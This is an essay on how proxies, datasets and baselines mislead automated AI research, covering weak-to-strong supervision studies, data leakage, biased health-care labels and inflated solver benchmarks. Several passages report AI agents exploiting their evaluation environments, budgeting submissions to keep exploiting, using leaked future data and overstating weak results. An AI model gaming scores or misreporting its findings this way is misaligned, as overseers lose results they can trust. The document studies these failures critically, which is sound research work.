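Cardiologists ran into this problem in the 1980s. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. It seemed clear that damaged tissue was producing stray electrical activity, which might trigger a fatal rhythm. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats very well, so doctors had reason to hope they would save lives.

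The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. According to the trial registry run by Veeva, it was randomised and double-blind, and 27 clinical centres began enrolling in June 1987. The trial planned to enrol 4,400 patients who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and mild symptoms or none.

Before assigning anyone to a drug or placebo, doctors tried the drugs on each patient to see whether the extra beats went away. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase, and the drugs had suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them (*Preliminary report*, 1989). Only those 1,727 went on to the randomised comparison, some of them to a third drug, moricizine. A drug had therefore already improved the chosen measure in everyone in the comparison, including the placebo group. If the treatment failed to save lives, a failure to suppress the beats could not be the explanation.

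In April 1989 the organisers stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to the final count in NEJM Journal Watch. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

Moskowitz points out in *The Immortal Killifish Problem*, an essay on AI in science, that a perfect optimiser could have ranked both drugs as spectacular candidates. Moskowitz treats every choice of proxy as a hypothesis that raising this number will advance the larger purpose, but also defends proxies because they let researchers screen thousands of candidates cheaply before testing a few on the outcome that matters. The trial's organisers did test that outcome by counting deaths, and without that count the drugs would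 still have looked successful.

Even a direct count of deaths measures a drug's effect only in the people in the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticises how doctors later extended the result to kinds of heart disease the trial had not covered.

### What people fixed in the weak-to-strong study

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had the nine Claude agents described earlier work on weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and the study used a small model to stand in for those people. The small model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a larger model learns from those labels. The agents looked for a training method that brings out what the larger model can do despite the wrong labels.

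Wen and colleagues also fixed nearly everything else. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (half a billion parameters) and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base (four billion). They chose this pair because the student was much better than the teacher, the teacher still did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours.

Wen and colleagues built three datasets of two-way choices: which of two chat replies is better, whether a maths answer is right, and whether a program is correct. Each had one test set similar to the training data and another from a different or harder source. The agents did their main search only on the chat data. Maths and coding were kept for checking the results, because the agents had found ways to get the answers there without using either the weak teacher or the student's own abilities.

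The four baselines were:

- training the student on all the teacher's labels;
- training it only on the labels the teacher was confident about;
- drawing out the student's own judgments without any labels;
- training the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge.

The formula for PGR, the agents' objective, is:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (fully supervised student − weak teacher)

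Each term is accuracy on the test set. The fully supervised student is the same large model trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% right and the fully supervised student gets 80%. A student that learns from the teacher and reaches 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points between them, so its PGR is 0.23. At 79.4%, its PGR would be 0.97.

PGR is an imperfect proxy because it depends only on how many answers are right. A student that ignored its teacher and got the answers some other way would score just as well, but its method would not help people supervise a more capable system.

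### From 0.23 to 0.97

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning baselines, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. In five more days, the nine agents reached 0.97. They used about 800 agent-hours, which cost roughly $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison favored the agents, because they could invent new methods and had the researchers' code to start from, while the researchers were tuning existing methods. A modest baseline also makes any gain look bigger. Still, a PGR of 0.97 is close to the maximum, and the agents reached it with methods that the researchers could understand.

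One of these methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates when the teacher tends to be wrong, combines the teacher's label with the large model's own prediction, and trains on the result. It then repeats the estimate using the newly trained student. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps only the half of the training examples whose labels best fit how the large model already groups similar texts. Wen and colleagues call this one "alien", meaning that people would be unlikely to think of it.

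The agents did better when each had its own starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. These directions were deliberately vague. A second team of nine without assigned directions improved more slowly and finished lower, though Anthropic reports that it still reached almost three times the human baseline.

To see why, Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families and measured how evenly the agents spread across them, using Shannon entropy:

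H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of agents working in family k. Nine agents in nine different families give 3.2 bits, and nine agents in one family give 0. The agents without directions soon gathered around a few approaches, mainly self-training, where a model learns from its own predictions. This resembles the crowding that Averroes Labs found when agents were free to choose their projects, except that here all the agents already shared one problem and one score.

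The agents also raised their scores in ways that didn't solve the problem. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the datasets difficult to exploit, but none of them had predicted these exploits before the runs. When they patched the environment, the agents found others. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions and kept exploiting the environment. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

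Repeated submissions make test scores less reliable even when no agent cheats. The agents could submit as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set, meaning data for choosing between models. Suppose 100 equally good models, each of which would get 70% of answers right in the long run, take a test with 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, the luckiest will score about 73.6%. In the worked example above, those extra 3.6 points would add 0.18 to the PGR without any improvement in the method. Information about the test answers can also reach a method more directly, which is a problem with the dataset.

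### How far the gains travelled

A method that solves the problem should also work on data the agents hadn't searched on. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods from the chat data to maths and coding, allowing themselves to adjust the settings but not the methods.

| Method | Chat replies | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| The second method | not given here | 0.75 | worse than before |

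The best method still did twice as well on coding as the human baseline. The second method relied heavily on what the large model could already do without training, and the model was much weaker at coding than at maths.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training infrastructure and a dataset of preferences about helpful chat replies. It gained 0.5 points, within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says the winning method lost its effect in production, and Anthropic's summary also calls it the most effective method. But the full study identifies it as the "unreliable witness" method, which had scored 0.78. The production trial therefore provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

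Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the larger model's opinions properly. They had asked it only for a one-token choice between A and B, and its preferences came out too weak to correct many labels. They may be right, but one would also expect a poor result if the method depended on peculiarities of the original models and data, which the researchers say the agents' ideas tend to exploit. One trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

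### What human direction adds

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. If agents can easily raise almost any number, the scarce skill is choosing a number, data and models that let them make progress without overfitting.

More human planning of the search seems to have made results worse. During development, the researchers tried a fixed workflow in which agents proposed ideas, made plans, wrote code, ran small tests and then trained in full. Agents did better without it, because they could first run a small experiment to check whether an idea's premise held. The researchers also tried giving agents a large pool of specific ideas written by Claude, which led to much worse results. Many of the ideas were variations on self-training, and many that sounded principled failed in practice. These findings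 come from development logs, and Wen and colleagues say they did not validate them at full scale.

The two conclusions are compatible. An agent gets feedback on its search every time it submits a method, and that feedback is often a better guide than a plan written beforehand. But the feedback doesn't show whether the score is worth raising, so somebody outside the search has to judge that.

Later work supports part of this. Chen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the April study, compared 30 runs that each started from one human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own directions, and found that the human ideas gave no advantage. The ideas came from researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Agents in both sets of runs had also read a survey of the published literature, so the experiment shows only that one more idea at the start made little difference, not that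 agents can do without human ideas.

The benefit of assigning different directions is less certain. Chen and colleagues gave five agents different human-written directions and saw no improvement. Across their ten problems, a broader spread of ideas was not associated with better scores either. Their agents used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and worked on problems with a large literature, so the April result may still hold for less familiar problems, though it is based on one team of nine agents in each condition.

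### Raising several numbers at once

Chen and colleagues also changed the objective. Their agents tried to reduce ten failures in AI models, including deception, flattery and invented facts. For each failure, the agents had three to five benchmarks to improve together, and the researchers kept one more hidden.

For each benchmark b, the score is

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

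where the baseline is the model before training and the optimum is a perfect score. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these values. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60%, but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore couldn't make up for failing one benchmark by doing very well on the others. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

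For all ten failures, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When the researchers gave agents only one benchmark to raise, the improvement did not generalise. This contrast is probably the most useful evidence so far on how to design an objective for automated researchers, although a set of benchmarks can still all fail to detect the same problem. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and none of those became a reported result.

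Anthropic also emphasises an experiment closer to production. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the trained model had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The training required only about 2,400 examples.

That score came from Petri, a tool that places a model in simulated conversations and looks for bad behaviour. The agent was raising the Petri score itself in this experiment, whereas in the main experiments Petri was an independent check that nobody used to choose methods. The researchers rejected methods that made the model more likely to recognise a test or to refuse harmless requests, which blocks two obvious ways to inflate the score. Even so, 65% is weaker evidence than the same figure on a hidden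 measure, and it covers only the ten failures.

Chen and colleagues first claimed in their paper's title that automated researchers could "reliably mitigate alignment failures", but in the later version they limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures. They explain that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so agents have no score to raise.

### When nobody can measure the target

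The UK's AI Security Institute had raised a broader form of this objection in May. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where people can verify success, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree. Raising PGR is a crisp task, but deciding what a high PGR implies about the safety of a future system is a fuzzy one.

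Researchers in the heart trial could count deaths under medical supervision and stop the trial. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research has no comparable test, because nobody can safely deploy a very capable system to see whether it causes a disaster. Researchers have to rely on proxies, and people have to judge whether the agents have improved the underlying property or only the proxy. Training agents to produce work that people approve of can make that judgment harder, because the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

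Anthropic hopes that crisp research will eventually help with fuzzy research. If agents discovered a weak-to-strong method that worked across many domains, people could use it to train agents to judge tasks that people can't easily check. Bowkis and colleagues also consider generalisation from easier tasks a leading option, but they point out that people would have to predict how well it works, since they can't directly check the results on hard tasks. The drop from 0.94 on maths to 0.47 on coding suggests that performance would be hard to predict even when both tasks have known answers.

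Agents have struggled when the research question came without a score to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits for each. The researchers who had written those papers graded the results and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

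The two agents did all the engineering and proposed directions similar to the authors'. But they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their credits unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

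Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written the results, and the models were older than those in Fujimura's runs. A second system did fail in similar ways on one of the questions. The experiment still shows that an agent's success at raising a given number is poor evidence that it can decide what would answer a question.

In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta asked an agent to build a measure. The agent, running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, wrote a benchmark of ten research tasks, watched other models attempt it, and revised it over ten rounds to make it hard but fair. In one version, people told the agent in a single sentence to test whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. In another, they gave it detailed instructions and a selection of sources. The table gives three models' scores on the final benchmarks,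 where a lower score means a harder benchmark.

| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1 | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the agent chose its own subject | 90 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and sources | 43.5 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

The agent never saw the results from Nemotron or Claude, so it had not just tailored the tasks to defeat the models whose results it did see. On a second subject, avoiding research ideas that have already failed, detailed help made less difference. Claude scored 84.4 with it and 90.7 without it.

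Meta's instructions gave the agent a different kind of help from Anthropic's detailed plans, so the two results need not conflict even though they look opposite. Anthropic's fixed workflow set out how to raise an existing score, while Meta's instructions covered what was worth measuring and how to recognise a good answer, which the agent could not learn from a score.

Difficulty is also a proxy, and an agent can raise it most easily by making the benchmark impossible. Li and colleagues therefore required the agent to supply a solution that scored at least 0.9, and had an AI judge check each benchmark for validity and usefulness. The judge was the same model that had written the benchmark, so it may have missed the same flaws. The condition without human direction was run only once, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the sources.

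## The dataset: what the chosen data can and cannot show

An automated researcher uses a dataset, the D of the research frame, to compute whatever number it raises. Usually somebody else collected the data, often for another purpose such as billing, and decided at the time what to record. The dataset may lack a variable that the answer depends on, contain the answers a method is supposed to predict, or include a column that doesn't measure what its users think it does.

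### Variables nobody recorded

Suppose a hospital has records of 850 patients. The records show whether each patient took an old drug or a new one, whether they had high blood pressure, and whether they recovered. The counts below come from *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule* (2019), but the medical story is made up.

| Patients | Recovered on the old drug | Recovered on the new drug |
|---|---|---|
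| High blood pressure | 50 of 200 (25%) | 180 of 360 (50%) |
| Normal blood pressure | 200 of 250 (80%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Everyone | 250 of 450 (56%) | 216 of 400 (54%) |

The new drug does better in both groups but slightly worse overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because 90% of the patients on the new drug had high blood pressure, compared with 44% of those on the old one, and patients with high blood pressure recover less often on either drug.

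Which drug the hospital should use depends on how the blood pressure readings came about. In one story, nurses took them before treatment, and doctors gave the new drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure. The fair comparison is then within each group. Of the 850 patients, 560 had high blood pressure and 290 did not, so the expected recovery rates if everyone took the same drug are:

new drug: 0.50 × 560/850 + 0.90 × 290/850 = 64%

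old drug: 0.25 × 560/850 + 0.80 × 290/850 = 44%

In the other story, doctors chose between the drugs without regard to how ill the patients were. Nurses took the readings after treatment, and the new drug had raised many patients' blood pressure. Comparing patients with equal blood pressure would hide the harm the drug does by raising it. The totals correctly show that the old drug is slightly better.

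No search through these three columns can show which story is correct. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, explains that the two causal structures are observationally equivalent, meaning that either one can produce any table the other can. Data from a thousand times as many patients would make the percentages more precise but would not help settle the choice of drug.

In this example the missing variable is the time of the reading, but recording it would not always be enough. Pearl shows that comparing patients with equal readings would give a biased answer, even if nurses took every reading before treatment, when one unrecorded factor affects both the reading and the choice of drug and another affects both the reading and recovery.

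*Simpson's Paradox* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) describes the same reversal in real data. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a larger share of known patients died in Italy than in China, yet within every age group the share was larger in China. An automated researcher with only the national totals could not have discovered the reversal.

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, gave Kosmos, the system that starts from a user's dataset and an open-ended goal, a mouse dataset that lacked a variable. The dataset contained measurements of chemicals in the brains of 17 mice, from an experiment in which cooling protected the brain from injury. Kosmos found, as the human researchers had, that the cooled brains had less of the raw material for nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and more of the finished nucleotides.

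Kosmos then tried to work out whether the cells were recycling old nucleotides or building new ones from scratch. It found no strong correlation between the nucleotides and the ingredients for building new ones, and concluded that the cells were recycling. But a high level of a chemical can mean that cells are making more of it or using less. Telling which requires measurements over time, and the dataset had only one time point for each brain, so Mitchener and colleagues say the conclusion can't be definitive.

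### Answers that leak into the data

Data leakage gives a method information about the test answers, which raises its score without making the method better. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) distinguish eight types of leakage in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*.

| Type of leakage | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score the model on its own training data |
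| Shared preprocessing | Researchers fill in missing values, or rebalance the data, using the training and test sets together |
| Shared feature selection | Researchers choose the model's inputs by looking at the test set as well |
| Duplicates | The same record appears in both sets |
| Illegitimate features | An input gives the answer away, such as blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure |
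| Temporal leakage | The model learns from data that are later than the events it has to predict |
| Dependent samples | Images of one patient appear in both sets, although the claim is about new patients |
| Biased test sample | The test set leaves out hard cases, such as borderline autism |

By 2023, researchers had found reviews from 17 fields that reported leakage, affecting 294 papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown by its May 2024 update to 41 papers reporting errors in 30 fields, with 648 affected papers. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, calls a figure of about 650 a vast underestimate.

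Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers that reported errors, so these totals don't measure how common leakage is. Among the larger reviews on the list, the share of affected papers runs from 18 of 122 in neuroimaging to 156 of 171 in law. The totals also depend on a broad definition of leakage that includes biased test samples, which earlier writers did not count.

A reanalysis of research on predicting civil wars covered 12 papers that tested predictions on separate data and shared all their code and data. Four had leakage, and they were the only four that claimed complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. One had filled in missing values using the training and test sets together. Two had wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and the fourth used inputs that were proxies for the outcome.

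When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three of the papers. In the fourth, the gap in the area under the curve shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. According to Princeton University, nobody could have caught any of these errors by reading the papers.

AI agents also use leaked information, at least when the task's framing does not rule it out. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict which hospital patients would die, using synthetic records whose columns included length of stay and later procedures, neither of which a doctor knows at admission. When told to maximise the area under the curve, with no mention of when the prediction had to be made, OpenAI's GPT-6-astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash each used such columns in 10 of 10 runs. When told to predict at admission, neither did so in any of 10 runs.

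Calling the first result cheating would be harsh, because the agents broke no instruction. A simple program with no language model, which repeatedly adds whichever column most improves the score, picks the same columns. The person who set the task had not specified when the prediction would be made, an omission that one added sentence corrected.

The instruction has not always prevented leakage. In August 2026, an older DeepSeek model given the same instruction leaked in 9 of 10 runs and GPT-4o in 4 of 10, though the full logs of those runs are missing. In a blinded chat run, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did not leak with or without the instruction. Since the models, interfaces and test software all changed between the two rounds, Bao and colleagues don't attribute the improvement to better models.

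The metric chosen as the objective can also hide leakage. On real records of 430,731 admissions, leakage raised the area under the curve by only 0.07, but it added 0.38 to a measure that reflects how many of the patients flagged as high-risk actually die. Someone who looked only at the area under the curve might conclude that a good model had improved slightly.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo and colleagues looked for leakage in general-purpose AI scientists and found none of the types they had defined in any run of The AI Scientist-v2. But some of the system's papers did not disclose that it had tested its method on only part of the supplied benchmark, or on data it had generated itself. Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents found other shortcuts to the answers in their maths and coding data. Checking for a predefined list of leaks and finding none therefore gives only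 limited reassurance.

### Labels that stand for something else

A dataset can pass every test for leakage and still mislead because of its label, the column a model learns to predict. US health systems use commercial software to pick patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

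The software was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Its label was the cost of each patient's care over the following year. Costs are recorded in every insurance claim, and care for sicker people costs more on average. The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median risk score, for example, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

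But Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to discrimination in medical care and lower trust in it. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Closing this gap would have raised the share of Black patients among those automatically enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

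To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three models on the same patients and changed only what each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk under each model.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
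| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicts the others' targets fairly well, so an ordinary accuracy check would not reveal a problem. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubles between the top and bottom rows. Testing on held-out data would not reveal the problem either, because the labels would also be costs.

Chronic conditions are an imperfect label too, since doctors can only diagnose the patients they see. But laboratory results and blood pressure readings supported the same conclusion.

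The label put patients in the wrong order, and doctors' later review corrected very little of this. Doctors saw the scores along with other information and could enrol patients with lower scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

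The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Changing only the model's label, to one that combined health and cost, reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

### Systems that begin with a dataset

The choice of data is especially important for systems such as Kosmos, because the dataset is most of what the user supplies. To measure how often Kosmos is right, Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of its reports by running their own analysis or searching the literature. The scientists did not see the code or papers Kosmos had relied on.

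| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 82.1% |
| Synthesis (interpreting the results) | 57.9% |
| All | 79.4% |

Kosmos was by far the weakest at the last step, interpreting results. Judging from the percentages, only 19 of the statements were syntheses and 11 of those were accurate, so the true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 80%. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and they report that it makes excessively strong claims.

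The 85.5% figure measures whether Kosmos analysed its dataset correctly, not whether it had the right dataset or chose the right analysis. A scientist who repeats an analysis on the same data will get the same answer even if the data are biased or the label is wrong. In early runs for three of the seven discoveries in the paper, Kosmos reached different results depending on how people had prepared the data. Kosmos dates from November 2025, and newer models may well interpret results better, but they can't analyse a variable missing from the dataset.

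AutoDiscovery, a tool from the non-profit institute Ai2, comes up with hypotheses about a dataset and tests them. It puts the results with the most Bayesian surprise first, meaning those furthest from what the model had expected. But a recording error can be as surprising as a discovery. Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) describes work with cancer researchers in which the tool produced hypotheses that were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense without expert context. The tool became much more useful once the researchers brought in their own knowledge.

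An AI tool's findings can depend heavily on the data it is given. Ai2 reports in *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* that a group of University of Washington students gave AutoDiscovery 24,000 simulated nuclear-reactor configurations. About half of its hypotheses were illogical, and none were worth pursuing. On real measurements from reactor experiments, the same tool found about 15 possible leads. The students thought it did worse on the simulated data because it measures surprise against expectations about the real world.

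Another group's data suggested that routine health tests may themselves wear out lithium batteries. This was only a correlation, and it could also appear if laboratories tested failing batteries more often. As with the two drugs, both explanations might fit the data but lead to opposite actions.

Ai2's two accounts, one of them a classroom report, describe the institute's own tool and give no accuracy rates, so they can't show how often surprise is misleading. Both openly report failures, which makes them more credible when they say that surprise can mislead than when they describe the tool's benefits.

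### Checking the data

A leakage audit is the easiest check. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a sheet of 21 questions on which researchers argue, for instance, that every input is legitimate and that the test set represents the population they make claims about. The sheet would have exposed the leakage in all four civil-war papers if the researchers had filled it in truthfully, but outsiders can't verify the answers without the code and data.

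Software can detect some kinds of data leakage. Truong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LeakageDetector 2.0*, built a tool that reads analysis code and flags overlapping data, shared preprocessing and repeated use of a test set. Judging whether an input is legitimate is harder to automate because it requires knowledge of the subject.

Bao and colleagues compared two ways of catching illegitimate inputs. A filter that looked for suspicious column names caught the leak in all ten runs, but in none after they disguised the names, for example by renaming length of stay as a "severity index". A program that traced each column to its source and checked when the information became available caught the leak every time. It also rejected columns with no stated source. However, it does not verify the source an agent states, so a false statement would get past it.

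Data from a second source can reveal faults that an audit of the first dataset misses. Kosmos analysed data on ageing mice and proposed that certain vulnerable neurons lose the enzymes that keep an "eat-me" signal hidden inside the cell membrane, which leads immune cells to clear those neurons away. Mitchener and colleagues found a weaker form of the same pattern in another group's mouse data and a similar trend in human brain tissue. They had to find those datasets themselves because Kosmos couldn't fetch outside data.

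A second data source helps only if it doesn't share the first one's flaw. The health software's maker had data on millions of patients across the country, and a model that predicted costs would probably have looked accurate on that data too, because unequal access to care affected bills everywhere. Comparing costs with blood tests revealed the flaw.

Sometimes no existing dataset can answer the question, and researchers have to take new measurements. If the hospital assigned the two drugs at random, the overall recovery rates would give the right answer whichever explanation about blood pressure was true. The battery question needs a controlled experiment, and the question about mouse brains needs measurements over time.

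*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a program can often check a candidate solution immediately and at almost no cost. A biomedical test is slow and expensive and may answer only part of the question, so automated research slows down when it needs one. The paper proposes that AI keep reviewing hypotheses as results arrive, while scientists choose which experiments to run.

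## The baseline: what a result is compared with

A score means little without a baseline to compare it with. If an automated researcher reports that its program finds 72 of 100 faulty welds in a set of X-ray images, readers cannot tell whether that is progress unless they know how many the existing program finds. The claimed advance is the difference between the two scores, and a large difference can result from a weak baseline as easily as from a strong method.

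### One method, three gains

Suppose the automated researcher tried 200 combinations of settings before its program reached 72. The researcher could compare the result with any of three baselines (the numbers are made up).

| Baseline | Faulty welds found, out of 100 | Gain for the new program |
|---|---|---|
| The factory's old program, with default settings | 60 | 20% |
| The old program, after 200 combinations of settings | 70 | 3% |
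| The best program available, from another industry | 72 | None |

Most of the 20% comes from tuning. Say that a random combination of settings gives the old program a score anywhere from 50 to 70, with every value equally likely. One attempt then averages 60, and the best of n attempts averages

50 + 20 × n/(n + 1)

which is 69.9 for 200 attempts. A renamed copy of the old program, tuned 200 times and compared with the untuned original, would show a gain of 16.5% without containing a new idea. Automated researchers can run hundreds of trials on their own methods cheaply, so an untuned baseline flatters them more than it would flatter a person. Anthropic's researchers guarded against this in their weak-to-strong study by tuning the baselines first.

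### Neural networks against standard solvers

Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as pressure vary over space and time. To solve one, engineers usually divide space into a grid and calculate each cell's value step by step. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the answers faster, and some have reported speedups of a thousand times or more.

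McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked these claims for equations about fluids. They searched the publications of every researcher they knew in the field, and then every article that cited either of two key papers. Of 358 promising articles, 82 compared a network's speed with that of a standard numerical method. The network was faster in 76 of these and slower in four, and the result was mixed in two. The review left out physics-informed neural networks, a popular type that researchers already knew to be slower.

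McGreivy and Hakim judged the 76 claimed wins by two rules. The comparison had to be at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method had to be efficient for that equation. Without the first rule, a solver run on a coarse grid can appear far better than the same solver run on a finer one, because the comparison counts the time saved but not the accuracy lost.

McGreivy and Hakim found that 60 of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful, and 14 passed. They gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure. The articles that passed tended to report smaller improvements.

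They also reran ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, and the standard method beat the network in seven. The table shows five of the ten.

| Problem | Original claim for the network | Against the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow in two dimensions | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Fluid flow in two dimensions, another network | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
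| A substance carried along by a flow | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation, often used to find pressure | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

In the first row, the network took 0.005 seconds and the standard solver took 2.2 seconds, but the solver used a fine grid of 256 by 256 cells. McGreivy and Hakim matched the network's accuracy with 7 by 7 cells, using a more elaborate formula inside each cell. The network was still seven times as fast as their solver, although it ran on a graphics processor and their solver ran on a laptop's CPU.

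The ten reruns mostly covered highly cited articles with simple geometries, so the seven-in-ten figure is not an estimate for the whole field. But the group that made the 80-fold claim later tried a stronger baseline itself, and that baseline was faster than a similar network-based solver.

Weak baselines make new methods look better than they are, and unreported negative results make those successes look typical. In a sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive results and none mentioned only negative ones. Three of the 76 articles used a stronger baseline in the main text than in the abstract.

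McGreivy and Hakim also compared the 76 articles with 60 on physics-informed networks, whose authors must have known that their networks were slower. The abstract compared speeds in 80% of the first group and 8% of the second. This contrast exaggerates the bias, because only articles that compared speeds somewhere could enter the first group. The second group still suggests bias, because 53 of its 60 articles never compared speeds, although their authors had run the standard solver to check accuracy.

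### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

A baseline can also be hard to choose when nobody disputes the result. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps those that score best. It had found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. DeepMind called this the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in that setting in 56 years, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls it a historical breakthrough.

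The textbook method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

Critics pointed out that a method with 48 multiplications was even older. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd used the identity

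a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

Each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products. The identity replaces those four with two products plus some corrections, so the entries need 32 products before corrections. Each correction depends on only one row or one column and needs calculating only once, which adds eight products for the rows and eight for the columns. The total is 48. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced it to 46.

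The identity works only if a₂b₂ equals b₂a₂, which is true of numbers but not generally of matrices. It therefore fails in the main use of such methods, multiplying large matrices, where each "entry" is itself a block of numbers and the method is applied again to multiply the blocks. Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods work on blocks because they never swap the order of a product. For N-by-N matrices, the number of operations grows roughly as N^2.807 with Strassen's method and N^2.792 with AlphaEvolve's.

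DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications in 2022, but the method works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

| Method | Multiplications | Works on blocks? | Fair comparison with AlphaEvolve's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen, applied twice (1969) | 49 | Yes | Yes |
| Winograd (1968) | 48 | No | Only for a single small matrix of numbers |
| Waksman (1970) | 46 | No | Only for a single small matrix of numbers |
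| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | Yes, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0 | No; it does not work for complex numbers |

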